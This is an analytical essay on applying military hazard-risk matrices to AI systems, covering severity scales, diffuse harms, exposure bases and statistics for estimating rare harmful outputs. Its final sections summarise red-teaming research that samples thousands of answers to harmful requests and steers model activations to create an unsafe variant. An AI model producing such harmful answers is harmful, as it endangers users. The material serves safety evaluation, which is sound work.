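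The B is also hard to interpret. Khlaaf bases the index on the probability of the hazard condition. Here that condition is an unrepresentative dataset, which is a fact once training is over. If the B instead describes missed cancers, it depends on the clinic. Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have dark skin, 2% of those patients have skin cancer, and the classifier misses a fifth of their cancers. It would miss a cancer in a dark-skinned patient about once every 830 scans. At a clinic where only 3% of patients have dark skin, it would do so about once every 8,300 scans. 882C's example numbers put the first clinic at level C and the second at level D. Both clinics fall under the domain "human health", so a useful domain would have to describe the patients too.

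The entry's last two fields are blank, so it does not show how a control would change the code. Retraining on more images of dark skin might reduce the probability. The clinic could also declare dark skin outside the classifier's domain, which would remove the hazard on paper but deny those patients the service. It is reasonable to bar a driving system from operating in rain, but excluding patients with dark skin would itself be discriminatory.

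The classifier is also an odd test of the proposal because it has only one application. One of the examples Khlaaf leaves unrated is another specialised system, a self-driving car in which an invalid speed-limit value causes uncontrolled acceleration. Neither example shows how separate ratings would work for one model with many uses.

### The revised tables

The 2023 severity table keeps the four categories from 2022 and changes some of the criteria.

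| Category | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | System loss | Significant system or asset loss |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may result in mental or physical harm; considerable asset loss |
| 3 Major | No asset criterion | Moderate asset loss |
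| 4 Minor | No asset criterion | Negligible asset loss |

A Critical rating no longer requires hospitalization, so discrimination can qualify. The inclusion of asset loss partly restores the financial criterion that the Codex analysis had dropped, but without specifying monetary amounts.

The revision also removes permanent partial disability and injuries to several people from Category 2. If a system blinds someone in one eye, the assessor can rate it Category 3, as an injury to "a few individuals", or Category 1, as direct harm, which still has no lower limit. Khlaaf refers readers to her appendix for the definitions of the losses, but the appendix does not contain them, so anyone using the table also needs the 2022 paper.

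Khlaaf's hazard risk index is a grid of the 20 codes from 1A to 4E, with no decision rule. A rating of 2B meant stopping operations under the 2022 rule, but in the 2023 version it only ranks the hazard against others. Khlaaf tells teams to add mitigations and recalculate until they have eliminated "all undesirable risk", but does not say which codes are undesirable.

Khlaaf's comments to a US government agency later in 2023, *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, likely explain the omission. She argued that legislatures and regulators should help set risk thresholds, because otherwise the public implicitly accepts thresholds chosen by companies with an interest in the outcome. She would let businesses set their own thresholds for low-harm uses that need no further regulation. This is a reasonable objection to OpenAI's rule, which left the decision to its own management.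 But the omission leaves an assessor with a finished table and no instruction to act on it.

Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper, calling it an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. This leaves ratings unsettled. An informal example in the paper rates biased completions from a language model as Critical and Occasional, or 2C, although the Codex analysis rated almost the same hazard 2B. The example defines Occasional as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a range that covers both level B and level C in 882C's example numbers.

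### Counting the combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly, from 243 with three options in each of the five categories to 3,125 with five. Khlaaf's lists give 17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 614,992. Fixing the application reduces this to 36,176 combinations, which would take one person about 6,000 hours, or roughly three working years, to consider at ten minutes each.

That count allows only one protected characteristic at a time. A classifier might work well for women and for black people overall but badly for black women. If an entry could include one characteristic or a pair, the 19 options would become 190, and the total for one application would rise to 361,760.

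Most combinations would produce nothing of interest, and an experienced team could skip many of them quickly. The team could also go through each list separately, which takes only 59 steps per application (16 + 17 + 19 + 7), but this could miss the interactions that Khlaaf wants assessors to examine. As a compromise, the team could cover every pair of entries from different lists at least once, as is common in software testing. That would take at least 323 combinations per application, the product of the two longest lists. Khlaaf does not propose this or any other rule for choosing combinations, so two teams could follow her method and examine very different hazards.

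Automated driving has the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says it is impossible to list every conceivable driving situation, so tests must cover the essential scenarios instead. It also says complex domains need something more general than tree-like structures. Khlaaf's categories and subcategories form such a tree, and they do not show which combinations are likely or even possible.

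### Who fills in the form

Khlaaf requires an assessment for each intended use but does not say who should do it. In the military process, a Program Manager works with the contractor, and both can open the hazard log. When a developer sells access to a model through an API, the developer knows the training data and the customer knows the use. The skin-cancer entry needs both kinds of knowledge, since a clinic can count its dark-skinned patients but cannot inspect the training images unless the developer shares them.

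Khlaaf comes closest to answering who should rate the hazards in her comments to the US agency. In safety-critical industries, she explains, licence holders must show that their use of a technology meets the regulator's goals, and they conduct or commission the necessary assessments. Applying this process to AI would make the customer responsible. But Khlaaf considers it too rigorous for uses that are not mission-critical, so it would not settle who should rate the hazards of a small firm's ordinary chatbot.

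Even the customer may not know how the model is being used. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) sorts requests to one platform for searching patient records into clinical care, research, administration, quality and safety, and education. It adds the label "not inferable" for requests whose purpose the reviewer cannot determine. An error in a billing query might cost money, while the same error in a treatment decision could injure someone, so a single rating for "health records" would again average over different severities.

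The ratings also need upkeep. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, warns that revising the domain is costly and slow if conditions drift and the model needs retraining. An update to a general-purpose model could force every customer to review their ratings at once.

### The model or the application

The case for rating applications is that the same flaw has different consequences in different settings. Khlaaf applies this reasoning to policy, arguing that AI rules should largely follow each sector's existing rules, with additions where AI causes new harms. She opposes a general licensing scheme because, she argues, it would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

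The case for rating the model is that some hazards exist before anyone chooses an application, or persist whatever the choice. In one of Khlaaf's own examples, people who label training data may have to read material that promotes hate crimes against people of their gender identity, and may suffer lasting mental illness as a result. She lists this harm under "marketing, advertising and microtargeting". But the labellers of a general-purpose model would suffer the same harm if the model were used to write poems, and listing the harm separately for each application would count it many times.

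Misuse is a more serious difficulty. An assessment "for each intended use" does not naturally cover a hostile group building a weapon, because no developer lists that as an intended use. An assessor could consider it under "security and defence", but a customer who uses the model for discharge notes has no reason to, and the group will not stay within anyone's stated domain. Only the developer, or whoever else controls access to the model, can do much about such misuse.

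The disagreement is partly about severity. Help with building a missile is Category 1 whatever product the model is in, so a developer can rate that hazard once for the whole model. The severity of biased code, however, depends on the program that contains it. Khlaaf and colleagues gave each hazard a single risk code in 2022. This was a fault for biased code, which the 2023 proposal corrects, but the proposal suits the missile hazard poorly. It would be more sensible to split the work, with the developer rating hazards whose severity does not depend on the use and telling its customers what it knows about the others.

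### Later work on models and agents

Defining a domain by hand is difficult even for specialised systems. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from data instead. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) used a language model to generate test cases and map where another model fails. They tried this on models trained on handwritten digits with some digits missing, and on a vision system that detects intruding aircraft. Finding the limits of the language model itself would take a much larger search than finding those of a specialised system.

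*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) covers AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools or machines. It recommends tying every claim about how widely an agent works to a stated place in a hierarchy of domains and tasks. A label such as "household, object manipulation, indoor" is much narrower than any of Khlaaf's 17 applications.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, went further and proposed checking that conditions stay within the domain while the agent works. Their domain covers physical conditions, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit.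 The corridor to another is badly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may continue below a set speed. The system also limits which tools the agent may use and how long it may act before the next check. If conditions fall outside the domain, the system restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

This makes the domain a limit enforced during operation, rather than only a description in a hazard log. The approach is still an untested proposal, and Bensalem and colleagues list changing conditions among the unsolved problems. It also requires the system to recognize the conditions it is operating in. A robot can measure the light in a corridor, but a text model cannot easily determine whether a question about a pathogen comes from a student or from someone who wants to poison people.

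A simpler way to enforce a domain is to restrict the agent's tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts general-purpose agents with agents built for a fixed set of tasks, such as an airline assistant that can only look up tickets, issue refunds and do other reservation work. An assessor can list everything the airline assistant can do and rate the hazards of each action. Coding agents such as Claude Code are general-purpose. They can edit files, run commands and reach the internet, so a list of their tools rules out few actions.

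## Rating the severity of diffuse harms

Even when an assessor can list everything an airline's AI assistant does, someone still has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the assistant misreads a fare rule and refuses $200 refunds to 100,000 passengers who are entitled to them. The refusals are spread evenly across 100 airports and ten months before anyone notices. The rating on the military severity scale depends on what the assessor counts as one mishap.

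| What counts as one mishap | Loss | Severity category |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger's refusal | $200 | 4 Negligible |
| All refusals at one airport | $200,000 | 3 Marginal |
| All refusals in one month | $2 million | 2 Critical |
| The whole error | $20 million | 1 Catastrophic |

A mishap in 882E can be a series of events. The Department of Defense tells engineers to add up the costs within a mishap but gives them no rule for where one mishap ends and the next begins. Engineers rarely need such a rule for a falling ramp, but if a software error recurs in 100,000 conversations, a reasonable person could count it as one mishap or as 100,000.

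The choice between rating a single refusal and rating the whole error also changes the probability level. Refusals happen continually, so a single refusal is 4A, a Medium risk that a Program Manager can accept. An error on this scale might happen sometime in the assistant's life, so the whole error could be 1C, a High risk that only the top buying official can accept. The Codex scale has the same problem, though it doesn't use dollar amounts. It puts one refused passenger, who suffers no long-term harm, in Category 4 and a consequential error affecting many people in Category 2.

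The $20 million may not count under a strict reading of 882E, because its list of costs does not include money wrongly kept from customers. The airline also gains the $20 million that its passengers lose, so the total across everyone involved would be zero. An assessor has to decide to count the passengers' losses and ignore the airline's gain before considering what units to use.

A decision about whether to deploy the assistant is best based on a severity rating for the error as a whole, because one fix would stop all the refusals and approving the assistant would expose every passenger to the error.

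### Harm without an event

Other harms do not come from a single error. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. The experts rated 24 AI risks, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. One expert, quoted anonymously, gave an example from kidney medicine. Doctors often estimate kidney function with a statistical formula, and some formulas overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. The expert supposed that this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, and asked whether to compare them with the outcome under the most plausible alternative. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance does not cover, a flawed formula might do less harm than no formula.

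When harms accumulate, whether there is any harm to rate can depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. This problem does not arise with a falling ramp, because the baseline is obvious.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well event-based rules detect diffuse harms. They applied an eight-criterion framework to ten incidents to assess whether each would have triggered an international response, when, and on what evidence. The framework worked for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked less well for harms that were individually small. In one case, users of xAI's Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but the researchers rated the whole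 pattern 4 or 5.

One proposed fix is to group incidents that share a root cause within a set period and rate the group. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT failures in finance, already requires firms to combine related incidents in this way. Someone must then decide how broadly to define a cause. For a general-purpose model, a broad cause such as "the model can generate images" would group so many incidents that the rating would almost always reach the top of the scale. A narrow one such as "this filter missed this phrase" would mean rating incidents one at a time again.

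Grouping also did not settle how to score the result. Gomez and colleagues report that it raised the deepfakes case and a second case, about psychological harm from chatbots, to level 4, the severity needed for escalation. But they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single harm category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no method for combining scores across categories. Presumably the assessors used their own judgement where the descriptions were insufficient. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

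Some harms continue indefinitely at a low level across a large population. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence of harm, since it counts people who show signs of illness, many of whom would have been ill without a chatbot. But it does show why event-based rules are hard to apply to standing conditions. Such a rule would either trigger alarms constantly or require no response, depending on whether the condition counts as an incident.

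Banks expect a certain amount of fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI, with alarms for sudden rises, sustained increases or the crossing of a fixed threshold. This would require agreed definitions and continuous data, most of which only the developers have. Anthropic, for example, tracks "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, but OpenAI's overlapping measure is defined differently, so nobody can combine the two. The fixed threshold is the most important of the three alarms. Without it, the developer would by default accept the initial level of harm as the baseline, and a harm that was severe from the start and never got worse would not trigger an alarm.

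Event-based records are a poor source for estimating diffuse harms. MIT warns users that its *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate reports in the public AI Incident Database, does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job displacement. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical study of such ratings, counts only 24 socioeconomic and environmental incidents out of 1,498, or under 2%. That share is weak evidence of how common such harms are, because people report individual events rather than harms that accumulate across them.

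### Harm that somebody intends

Malicious actors account for the largest group of incidents in the same data, with 567, or 38%. An 882E mishap must involve "unintentional" harm, which on a plain reading excludes most of these incidents.

The definition does not specify whose intention matters, though. The question seldom arises with the truck, because the army owns it and its soldiers drive it. But a developer who sells access to a model may not intend the fraud that a customer commits with it. If the developer's intention is what matters, the fraud is an unintended effect and misuse already belongs in the matrix. Stating this in the definition would be safer than relying on an assessor to read it that way.

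In May 2026, a US House subcommittee proposed an AI incident programme for the Department of Defense. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the draft covers events where a system causes or could foreseeably cause "unintended harm", operates outside approved guardrails, or materially degrades in performance. The guardrail clause would cover some misuse regardless of the user's intent. The draft does not define the harms.

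Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria. A thousand deaths are equally severe whether or not someone intended them, and responders rarely know the intent when they first assess an incident. International health rules also require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate.

Including misuse makes severity ratings less useful for telling hazards apart. The worst credible outcome of an accident depends on what the system does, but with misuse it also depends on the most capable person who might get hold of the system. A model that writes convincing emails could support a fraud of almost any size, and if assessors follow that reasoning, many ordinary abilities end up in Category 1. Intent also matters when choosing controls, because a warning label or a training course does nothing to stop someone who wants to cause the harm. Assessors could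 keep that information with little extra work by recording intent beside the code without letting it change the severity.

A system can also cause harm while working as planned, without misuse or an accident. For example, a hiring tool designed to reject applicants with career gaps may screen out many mothers. 882E already counts environmental harm from planned events as a mishap, and one more sentence could extend that exception to harm to people's rights or livelihoods. But job losses from a product that works well would then also count as a mishap, and the hazard log would become a judgement on whether the product should exist.

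### Who bears the harm

A $20 million loss has the same severity in MIL-STD-882E whether one insurer pays it or 100,000 passengers do. Split equally, the loss is $200 per passenger, which might be a minor annoyance to some but a month's rent to others. Microsoft says in its guidance on classifying AI incidents that who is affected, and how, matters more than traditional security metrics can capture.

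The simplest repair is to record the distribution of harm in a separate field. The AI Incident Database has a field for the basis on which harm was unevenly distributed, which lists race for 23 incidents, sex for 13, religion for 7, national origin or immigrant status for 6 and age for 5. A later set of fields records whether an incident involved a minor, affected access to public services or violated rights, alongside a level for tangible harm. Separate fields keep information that a single code would lose, but they do not affect who has to approve the risk unless the decision rule uses them. The note about distribution that Khlaaf and colleagues attached to biased code had the same weakness.

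Gomez and colleagues would instead let the victim's vulnerability change the severity level. They point out that deepfakes of children are legally distinct from those of adults, and that a chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use the results to rate incidents. The proposal doesn't specify how many levels to add. Assessors would also need sensitive data about the people harmed, and they couldn't raise the rating of a harm already in the top category.

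*AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks groups of stakeholders by how severely an AI system could harm them, then calculates how concentrated each type of harm is across the groups. The method uses only the order of the groups, so nobody has to estimate how many times worse one group's harm is than another's, but someone still has to rank them. A measure of concentration can supplement a severity rating but not replace it, because concentration can fall when a harm spreads from one group to everyone, even though the situation has not improved.

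In the military process, users must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. If a harm from an AI model would fall mainly on one group, a similar rule could require agreement from someone who represents that group, whatever the harm's severity code. Finding a legitimate representative would be harder than in an army.

### Above catastrophic

Category 1 has no upper limit, so it includes both a fatal accident and a pandemic. This makes little difference when the harm is likely, because 1A, 1B and 1C are all High, but it matters much more when the harm is unlikely.

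The Improbable level, E, generally means a probability below one in a million. Two hazards could each have a 1 in 2 million chance of occurring during a product's life, but one would kill one person and the other ten million. Both would have the code 1E, a Medium risk that a Program Manager can accept, but the expected number of deaths is 0.0000005 for the first and 5 for the second.

More severity categories would separate a single death from mass death. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), for example, has six levels, ranging from one death to more than 500 million. But a new category helps only if it leads to different decisions. Mass death would have to be rated High or Serious even at probability level E, or the same manager who can accept the risk of a single death could still accept the risk of mass death.

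If a severity scale has few categories, extending it to cover larger harms moves accidents that kill one or a few people into lower categories. On the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues used, one death falls in the middle category. If a hospital or car maker adopted this scale and still required senior approval only for the top two levels, a junior manager could accept a hazard that might kill 99 people. It is safer to keep the old top category unchanged and add new ones above it.

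The top severity category lacks other distinctions besides scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the number of people affected from the intensity of the harm to each person, which it grades as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to contain or undo. Both distinctions would help with diffuse harms. The refund error, for example, affects many people mildly, and the airline can reverse it by paying them. But each extra axis multiplies the number of cells that need a decision rule. The playbook also uses economic impact as a stand-in for both of its axes, which again measures deaths in dollars.

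### Severity scales made for AI

The scale in the Delphi study (a survey run in repeated anonymous rounds) covers ten types of harm. The table shows four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
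| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Over 1 million people, up to a societal collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

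The other six types are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, and violations of human or civil rights. There is no column for psychological harm.

The scale has no severity level for a loss of $50 billion. In an earlier draft, Catastrophic started at $10 billion, but six people who tested the survey found this too low compared with the other descriptions. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the gap because adding another level would have made the survey harder to complete.

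MIT's tracker also has five severity levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, but it covers 13 types of harm. The first ten were adapted from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity as a future feature, so the levels were also added later.

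Gomez and colleagues cite the legal thresholds in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. DORA's criteria include an impact on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries and a cost above €100,000. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that guidelines from China's national cybersecurity standards body rank generative-AI incidents partly by business losses and the importance of the service and data.

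The refund error ranks very differently on these scales. Its $20 million total is in the top category of 882E but the middle level of the Delphi scale. Even if lost refunds counted as property damage, the total would be only 2% of the Californian figure. The same error at a bank would fall just short of DORA's client threshold but far exceed its financial one.

Anyone who borrows an incident scale for a hazard matrix should also check whether it rates actual or potential harm, because the matrix needs potential harm. For example, security researchers gained access to an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 but thought an attacker could have caused harm rated 4 or 5.

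### Deaths and democracy on one scale

The Delphi study rates harms to rights, democracy and privacy on the same five levels as deaths, and its experts gave each risk an overall severity across all ten types of harm. Authoritarian takeover is on the same level as up to a million deaths, but the researchers warn that the descriptions within a level may not be equivalent. They say authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

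The mismatch exists even between deaths and money. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 casualties or $100 million. If "casualties" means deaths, both levels equate one death with $1 million. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. (The corresponding figure in 882E is $10 million.) An assessor who uses the scale applies its implied prices for a life, though nobody proposed them as such.

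The low financial threshold for the Catastrophic level matters especially for diffuse harms. A loss of about $12 per person worldwide totals $100 billion, which puts it at the same level as a million deaths. One expert thought that even with practical safeguards it would be hard to keep the cost of AI bias below $20 billion a year. One year at that rate falls in the gap between Severe and Catastrophic, but the total over the study's five-year period is $100 billion, which is Catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if current practices continue. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the descriptions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

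The case for a common scale is mostly practical. An organisation with a limited budget has to choose between preventing injuries and preventing discrimination, and it can't do so if each has its own scale. Systems built on casualties and dollars also tend to leave out harms that are hard to count. A harm with no column on the scale can be hard to rate. The Delphi study asked experts about the welfare of AI systems, for which its scale had no description, and told them to adapt the one for human rights. They found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of the risk.

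In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) described the original ten-type scale behind MIT's tracker and explicitly did not claim that a level in one category equals the same level in another. The Delphi study, which has Mylius among its many co-authors, adapted an earlier version of that scale and used it to compare levels across categories. It also reports averages, such as 3.49 out of 5 for dangerous capabilities. Averaging assumes that the steps between levels are equal. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* points out that severity labels of this kind establish an order, which does not by itself justify that assumption.

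Qualitative categories of harm are also harder to rate consistently. CSET separates tangible from intangible harm partly because data on tangible harm are less noisy. In informal checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale, which can be the difference between voter suppression and global democratic collapse. These discrepancies were more common in the qualitative categories.

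Gomez and colleagues also raise a moral objection to their own framework. Putting deaths, distress, loss of dignity and political manipulation on one numbered scale treats them as comparable, and whoever sets the thresholds decides which harms get attention.

Separate scales would avoid false precision in the ratings, but the organisation would still have to compare different types of harm. If 50 deaths and a nationwide breach of medical records both require the chief executive's signature, the organisation has ranked them together, whatever ratings it gives them. It would be more honest to rate each type of harm separately, as MIT does, and then publish the level at which each type triggers a given decision. Outsiders could then see how many deaths the organisation ranks with a breach of a million records, and dispute the comparison.

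## Estimating how often harm will occur

After rating how bad a harm would be, assessors assign a letter for how often they expect it to happen. The Department of Defense defines frequency as the actual or expected number of mishaps during a stated amount of exposure. The unit of exposure, called the exposure base, could be the life of one item, a missile firing, a flight hour, a mile driven or a year of service. For an AI service, it could be one conversation, a year of one person's use or a week of the whole service's use. Each programme chooses its own base and must document the numbers it uses.

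Someone also has to define the event being rated. A model's bad output is a mishap only if it leads to harm. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the patient may ignore it or a pharmacist may catch it. Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose in one conversation in 10,000, and one wrong dose in 200 injures someone. The injury rate is then one in 2 million conversations. By 882E's example numbers, the wrong doses are Remote (level D) and the injuries are Improbable (level E). 882E's levels apply to mishaps, so the correct level is E, provided the assessor has evidence for the one-in-200 figure.

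The data must come from the kind of use the rating covers. For example, a chatbot's answers to exam questions are poor evidence of how it will answer worried parents.

### One failure rate, five letters

A rate of one injury in 2 million conversations is half the one-in-a-million threshold for Improbable. If a service had 100 million users who each held ten conversations a week, or a billion in total, that injury rate would mean 500 people injured every week.

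The table applies 882E's example numbers to this one failure rate, using five exposure bases.

| Exposure base | Conversations | Expected injuries | Probability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.0000005 | E Improbable |
| One user for a year | 520 | 0.00026 | D Remote |
| A small firm for a year | 10,000 | 0.005 | C Occasional |
| A larger firm for a year | 100,000 | 0.05 | B Probable |
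| The whole service for a week | 1 billion | 500 | A Frequent |

The written descriptions in 882E lead to the same contradiction. If the item is one conversation, an injury is "so unlikely" that the assessor can assume it will not happen, which is level E. If the fleet is the whole service, three people are injured every hour, which fits "continuously experienced", or level A. For an injury that could be fatal, the code is either 1E (Medium risk) or 1A (High risk). The appendix prints the same example numbers beside both the item and the fleet descriptions, so they do not show which level to use. A footnote says only that the programme should define the size of the fleet.

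The US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) addresses this problem for aircraft by fixing the exposure base as one flying hour or one sortie and setting its own probability ranges to match. A probability of 1 in 50,000 is Occasional on the Air Force's scale but Remote on 882E's example scale.

The bulletin also requires a separate estimate of expected future losses for Serious and High risks. In its example, a hazard destroys an aircraft once in every 100,000 flying hours. A test programme that flies 100 hours has about a one in 1,000 chance of losing an aircraft, while a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year can expect to lose one annually. Both have the same risk code, so the official who signs needs the estimate of losses to see the difference. An entry for the chatbot could likewise read "1E per conversation, 500 injuries expected per week", so that readers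 don't mistake it for a minor problem.

The best exposure base matches the decision. A clinic choosing whether to use the chatbot should count a year of its own patients, while a developer releasing it to everyone should count the whole service. For a very large service, however, the letter is almost useless. At a billion conversations a week, any harm more common than about one in 10 billion conversations is Frequent on a weekly basis. A harm that happens every ten weeks gets the same letter as one that happens 500 times a week, so the expected number of injuries is more informative than the code.

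### Random and systematic failures

A hydraulic seal fails because it wears out, so its manufacturer can run a few hundred seals until they leak and measure the average time to failure. Software instead fails because of a fault in its design, and the same conditions will tend to trigger the fault again. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. Engineers call this kind of fault systematic, and only changing the design or a similar factor can remove it.

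Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that it does not help engineers find the design problems behind the failures. She thinks the difficulty is greater for machine-learning models because they are so large and complex and do not behave deterministically. (882E doesn't rate ordinary software by its probability of failure either.)

One reply is that a systematic fault still has a measurable rate if the inputs vary. Suppose a program always miscalculates doses for babies under 2 kilograms. The fault is completely predictable, but if one patient in 5,000 at a hospital is that small, the program will get one dose in 5,000 wrong there. In general, the failure rate is

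$$r = \sum_x u(x)\,p(x)$$

where $u(x)$ is the share of use that consists of input $x$, and $p(x)$ is the probability of failure on that input. For the dose program, $p(x)$ is always 0 or 1. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next, and $p(x)$ can be anything in between. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's "elicitation probability", and estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular one.

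Engineers already use rates that depend partly on the surroundings. The USAF bulletin lists bird strikes among the hazards for which a constant rate may be justified, although an aircraft's chance of hitting a bird depends on where it flies. The bulletin advises more caution with parts that wear out, because their failure rates change with age.

A rate does exist, but it depends on both the model and what users ask it. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a question that the model answers harmfully half the time, and the model gives no other harmful answers. The overall rate is then 5 in 10 million. If a popular video makes the question ten times as common, the rate rises to 5 in a million and weekly injuries rise from 500 to 5,000, even though the model is the same.

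Systematic failures also make redundancy less effective. A second cylinder on the truck's ramp helps because two seals seldom fail together, but a second copy of the same model is likely to make similar mistakes on the same prompts. Khlaaf's point about finding design problems still stands, because an engineer who knows the rate of harm still doesn't know which questions cause it. But her own hazard risk index needs a probability, which requires some estimate of that rate.

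### Three million clean trials

The most direct way to estimate a rate is to run the model many times and count the failures. If there are none, the rate could still be above zero. With a true failure rate of $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

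On 882E's example numbers, a tester needs about 30 trials without a failure to support level B, 300 for C, 3,000 for D and 3 million for E, which is a rate below one in a million. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts. With one answer to each prompt, even a test with no failures supports only level C or D per conversation.

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials, and five failures raise it to 10.5 million. If the chatbot's rate of 5 in 10 million came from a test with five failures in 10 million trials, the test would not quite support level E, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.05 in a million.

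Testing the whole service requires far more trials. The service handles 52 billion conversations a year. To show that it should injure fewer than one person a year, a tester would need about 156 billion trials without an injury, equal to three years of its traffic.

The trials must also be drawn independently from the population of uses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, or 3.13 million answers per model. Even if every answer had been harmless, the result would have supported a low average rate of harmful answers only for those 313 requests.

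The tester must then have all these answers graded, usually by another language model. If the grader misses half the failures, the tester needs 6 million clean trials instead of 3 million. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, which a person has to check before the tester can call the run clean.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

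Angell and colleagues show how much a small test can miss. They gave five small open models harmful requests, without using tricks to bypass the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests to which a model gave at least one answer that the grader scored as harmful.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
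| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column comes from answers in which the model always picks its most likely next word, and the second from answers with normal random variation. The second column is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader made such errors less often than that, at least for this model, but the exact percentages still depend on the grader.

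#### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They changed each model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version.

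Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would show no failures about 95% of the time.

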